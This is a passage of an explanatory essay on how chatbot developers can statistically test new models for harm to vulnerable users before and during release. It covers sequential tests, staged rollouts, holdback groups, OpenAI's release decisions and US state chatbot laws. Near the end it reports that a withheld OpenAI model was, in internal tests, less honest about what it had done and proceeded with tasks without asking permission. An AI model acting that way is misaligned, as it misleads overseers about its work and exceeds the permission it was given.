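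If the models are equally good, the average score stays at 1 because 1.2 and 0.8 average to 1. A score that can't be negative and averages 1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the false alarm rate is at most 5% even if the developer checks after every response and never stops testing. If the new model fails 15% of affected users, the score reaches 20 after about 150 harmful responses on average, and by then the new model has caused about 30 more than the old one would have. If it fails 30%, the score reaches 20 after fewer than 40 harmful responses on average, including about 19 extra ones.

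Always-valid confidence intervals apply the same idea to every possible difference between the models. An always-valid 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true difference throughout the entire test, while an ordinary one is reliable only at a single moment chosen in advance. With the same data, the always-valid interval is at least 50% wider.

A developer can run many checks that can only stop a test. These checks may block more harmless models, but they can't increase the chance of releasing a bad one, as Schultzberg and colleagues point out for their own rule. A developer does increase that chance by checking a safety metric every day and releasing the model on the first day it looks good. In their simulation, Schultzberg and colleagues checked for deterioration ten times but ran the non-inferiority tests only once, at the end, which is a good design for chatbot tests too.

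Some events should lead to a pause without any statistics. If the new model gives one suicidal user detailed instructions, the developer should investigate immediately, even though a single case can't show that the old model is safer.

### Who watches the results

In many large drug trials, an independent board of doctors and statisticians reviews the results as the trial runs. The board knows which patients got which treatment, but the company and the trial's doctors usually don't. It can recommend stopping the trial if one treatment is doing harm.

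The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why such a board needs to see more than the main metric. Researchers gave patients only drugs that had already suppressed their irregular heartbeats. By 1989, 56 of 730 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo, and the researchers stopped giving those two drugs. Doctors had been prescribing them because they improved a measurement that seemed closely related to survival, and thumbs-up ratings are much less closely related to a user's welfare.

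A chatbot developer would have to adapt this arrangement, because a live test may last only a week and a company may run too many for outside experts to meet about each one. The experts could approve the margins and stopping rules in advance, let software apply them, and review cases where the company wants an exception. They would need access to results for vulnerable users and the right to publish their objections if the company overruled them. Without that right, their advice might have as little effect as the expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o did.

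### Staged release and a group kept on the old model

Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes staged release as a compromise between risk and certainty. Microsoft first tries some changes on groups such as its own employees or volunteer testers. It then releases these changes to 1% of ordinary users, then 5%, then 10%, and so on, measuring the effect at each step.

Employees are of little use for finding harm to people in crisis, because 10,000 of them would include about seven with signs of psychosis or mania. The later stages are more useful, at least for a product as large as ChatGPT:

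| Share of 800 million users in each arm | Affected users per arm | Chance that an equally good model passes with a 1-point margin | Extra harmful responses a week if the new model fails 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,600 | 55% | 280 |
| 5% | 28,000 | 99% | 1,400 |
| 10% | 56,000 | Over 99% | 2,800 |

At 1%, the test would almost certainly detect a rise from 10% to 15%, so the developer could stop before exposing more people. If the test found no such harm, the developer could expand it to 5% and use the non-inferiority test to decide on the full release. Going straight to 5% would expose five times as many people to a harm that the smaller test could have found.

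After a release, the developer can keep a small random group of users on the old model for some months. This holdback group can reveal harms that develop slowly, such as dependence on the chatbot. It also provides a comparison when a news story or a holiday changes what people talk about. With 1% of ChatGPT's users held back and everyone else on the new model, the smallest detectable rise from 10% would be about 1.1 points, compared with 1.6 points for two arms of 1% each.

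OpenAI said it would keep measuring safety after launching GPT-5.1 and use the results to decide whether to add safeguards, such as sending more messages to safer models. It didn't mention a holdback group.

A holdback group can also catch mistakes that affect both arms of a test. Microsoft describes a test of its news site in which a configuration error removed the search box from both arms. User satisfaction and engagement fell sharply, but equally in both, so comparing the arms showed no difference. Microsoft found the error only by comparing them with a separate group of users who weren't exposed to the test's code. A chatbot developer that accidentally turned off its crisis router in both arms would need such a group to notice.

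Keeping people on an old model can harm them too. If the new model reduces the failure rate from 10% to 7%, keeping 1% of ChatGPT users on the old model as a holdback group would expose them to about 170 extra harmful responses every week. The developer should end the holdback once it has clear evidence that the new model is safer for them.

### What OpenAI blocks

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its future models. It did not say what score would block a release, and its safety document for GPT-5.1 doesn't give a margin either. The company launched GPT-5.1 Instant the next month despite the uncertain worsening on emotional reliance described earlier. A non-inferiority test would probably have blocked the model until OpenAI had more data. However, the new model did better in the live test than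 the August version.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports a similar decision about a voice model, this time based on pre-release tests. On difficult prompts from real conversations, the failure rate for emotional reliance rose from 12% with the previous voice model to 18% with GPT-Live-1. OpenAI called this a slight regression that was not statistically significant and released the model in July 2026.

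An increase from 12% to 18% is not slight, and it would be statistically insignificant only in a small test. If the replies were independent and OpenAI used the usual 5% threshold, it must have tested fewer than about 270 prompts, and the confidence interval would extend to a rise of at least 12 points. The release may still have been right, because failures on self-harm fell from 11% to 4% on the same kind of prompt, and failures on emotional reliance fell from 28% to 9% on artificially generated prompts. OpenAI could have made that argument explicitly instead of relying on the lack of significance.

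GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm in long simulated conversations. Even a deterioration rule would have blocked its August 2026 release if OpenAI had applied the rule to those conversations.

OpenAI does hold back models for other reasons. In September 2026 it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had also required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of this general kind, before its own staff could use the model. So the company can cancel an important launch because a model is worse than the previous one,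 but it has not publicly reported doing so because of a live test result for people in crisis.

### What US state laws require

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve require companies to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer them to crisis services. Companies can meet this requirement by having a protocol, without comparing models, so a new model can comply even if it detects and refers these users less reliably than the previous one.

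California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. The California Legislature also required companies to report every year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that these reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and can't include information that identifies users.

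These counts will be weak evidence of whether a chatbot is safe. The number of referrals can rise because more users are in crisis, because the detector raises more false alarms, or because the model has improved. The law requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal points out that it gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Two companies with equally vulnerable users could therefore report very different numbers.

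In October 2026, New York passed a law that bans a dozen kinds of chatbot behavior toward users under 18, including flattery and encouraging secrecy, starting January 1, 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). A ban effectively sets the tolerated rate at zero. Developers can use tests to find violations, but no test can prove that a model will never flatter a child. By the rule of three, even 10,000 replies without a violation are compatible with a rate of three in 10,000.

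California's Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026, comes closest to requiring a safety test before release. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that allows minors to use its chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version in the state. It must also summarize its evaluations, describe its methods, and take reasonable steps to reduce any risk it finds. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

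A live test makes a new model available to users, so a company would apparently have to complete this assessment before testing the model on Californians. This timing favors replay and other methods that don't expose users to the new model. The law does not specify a margin, a sample size or a level of statistical power.

Larger companies also need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. They need an additional audit before publicly releasing a substantially modified chatbot if their own assessment shows an increased risk to children. This second requirement has the same weakness as a deterioration test. A company that evaluates its new model on 50 conversations is unlikely to find an increased risk, and so may avoid the audit, while a company that uses 10,000 may have to pay for one. California could remove this incentive to run small evaluations by requiring an audit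 unless the company's assessment rules out an increase in risk larger than a stated margin.
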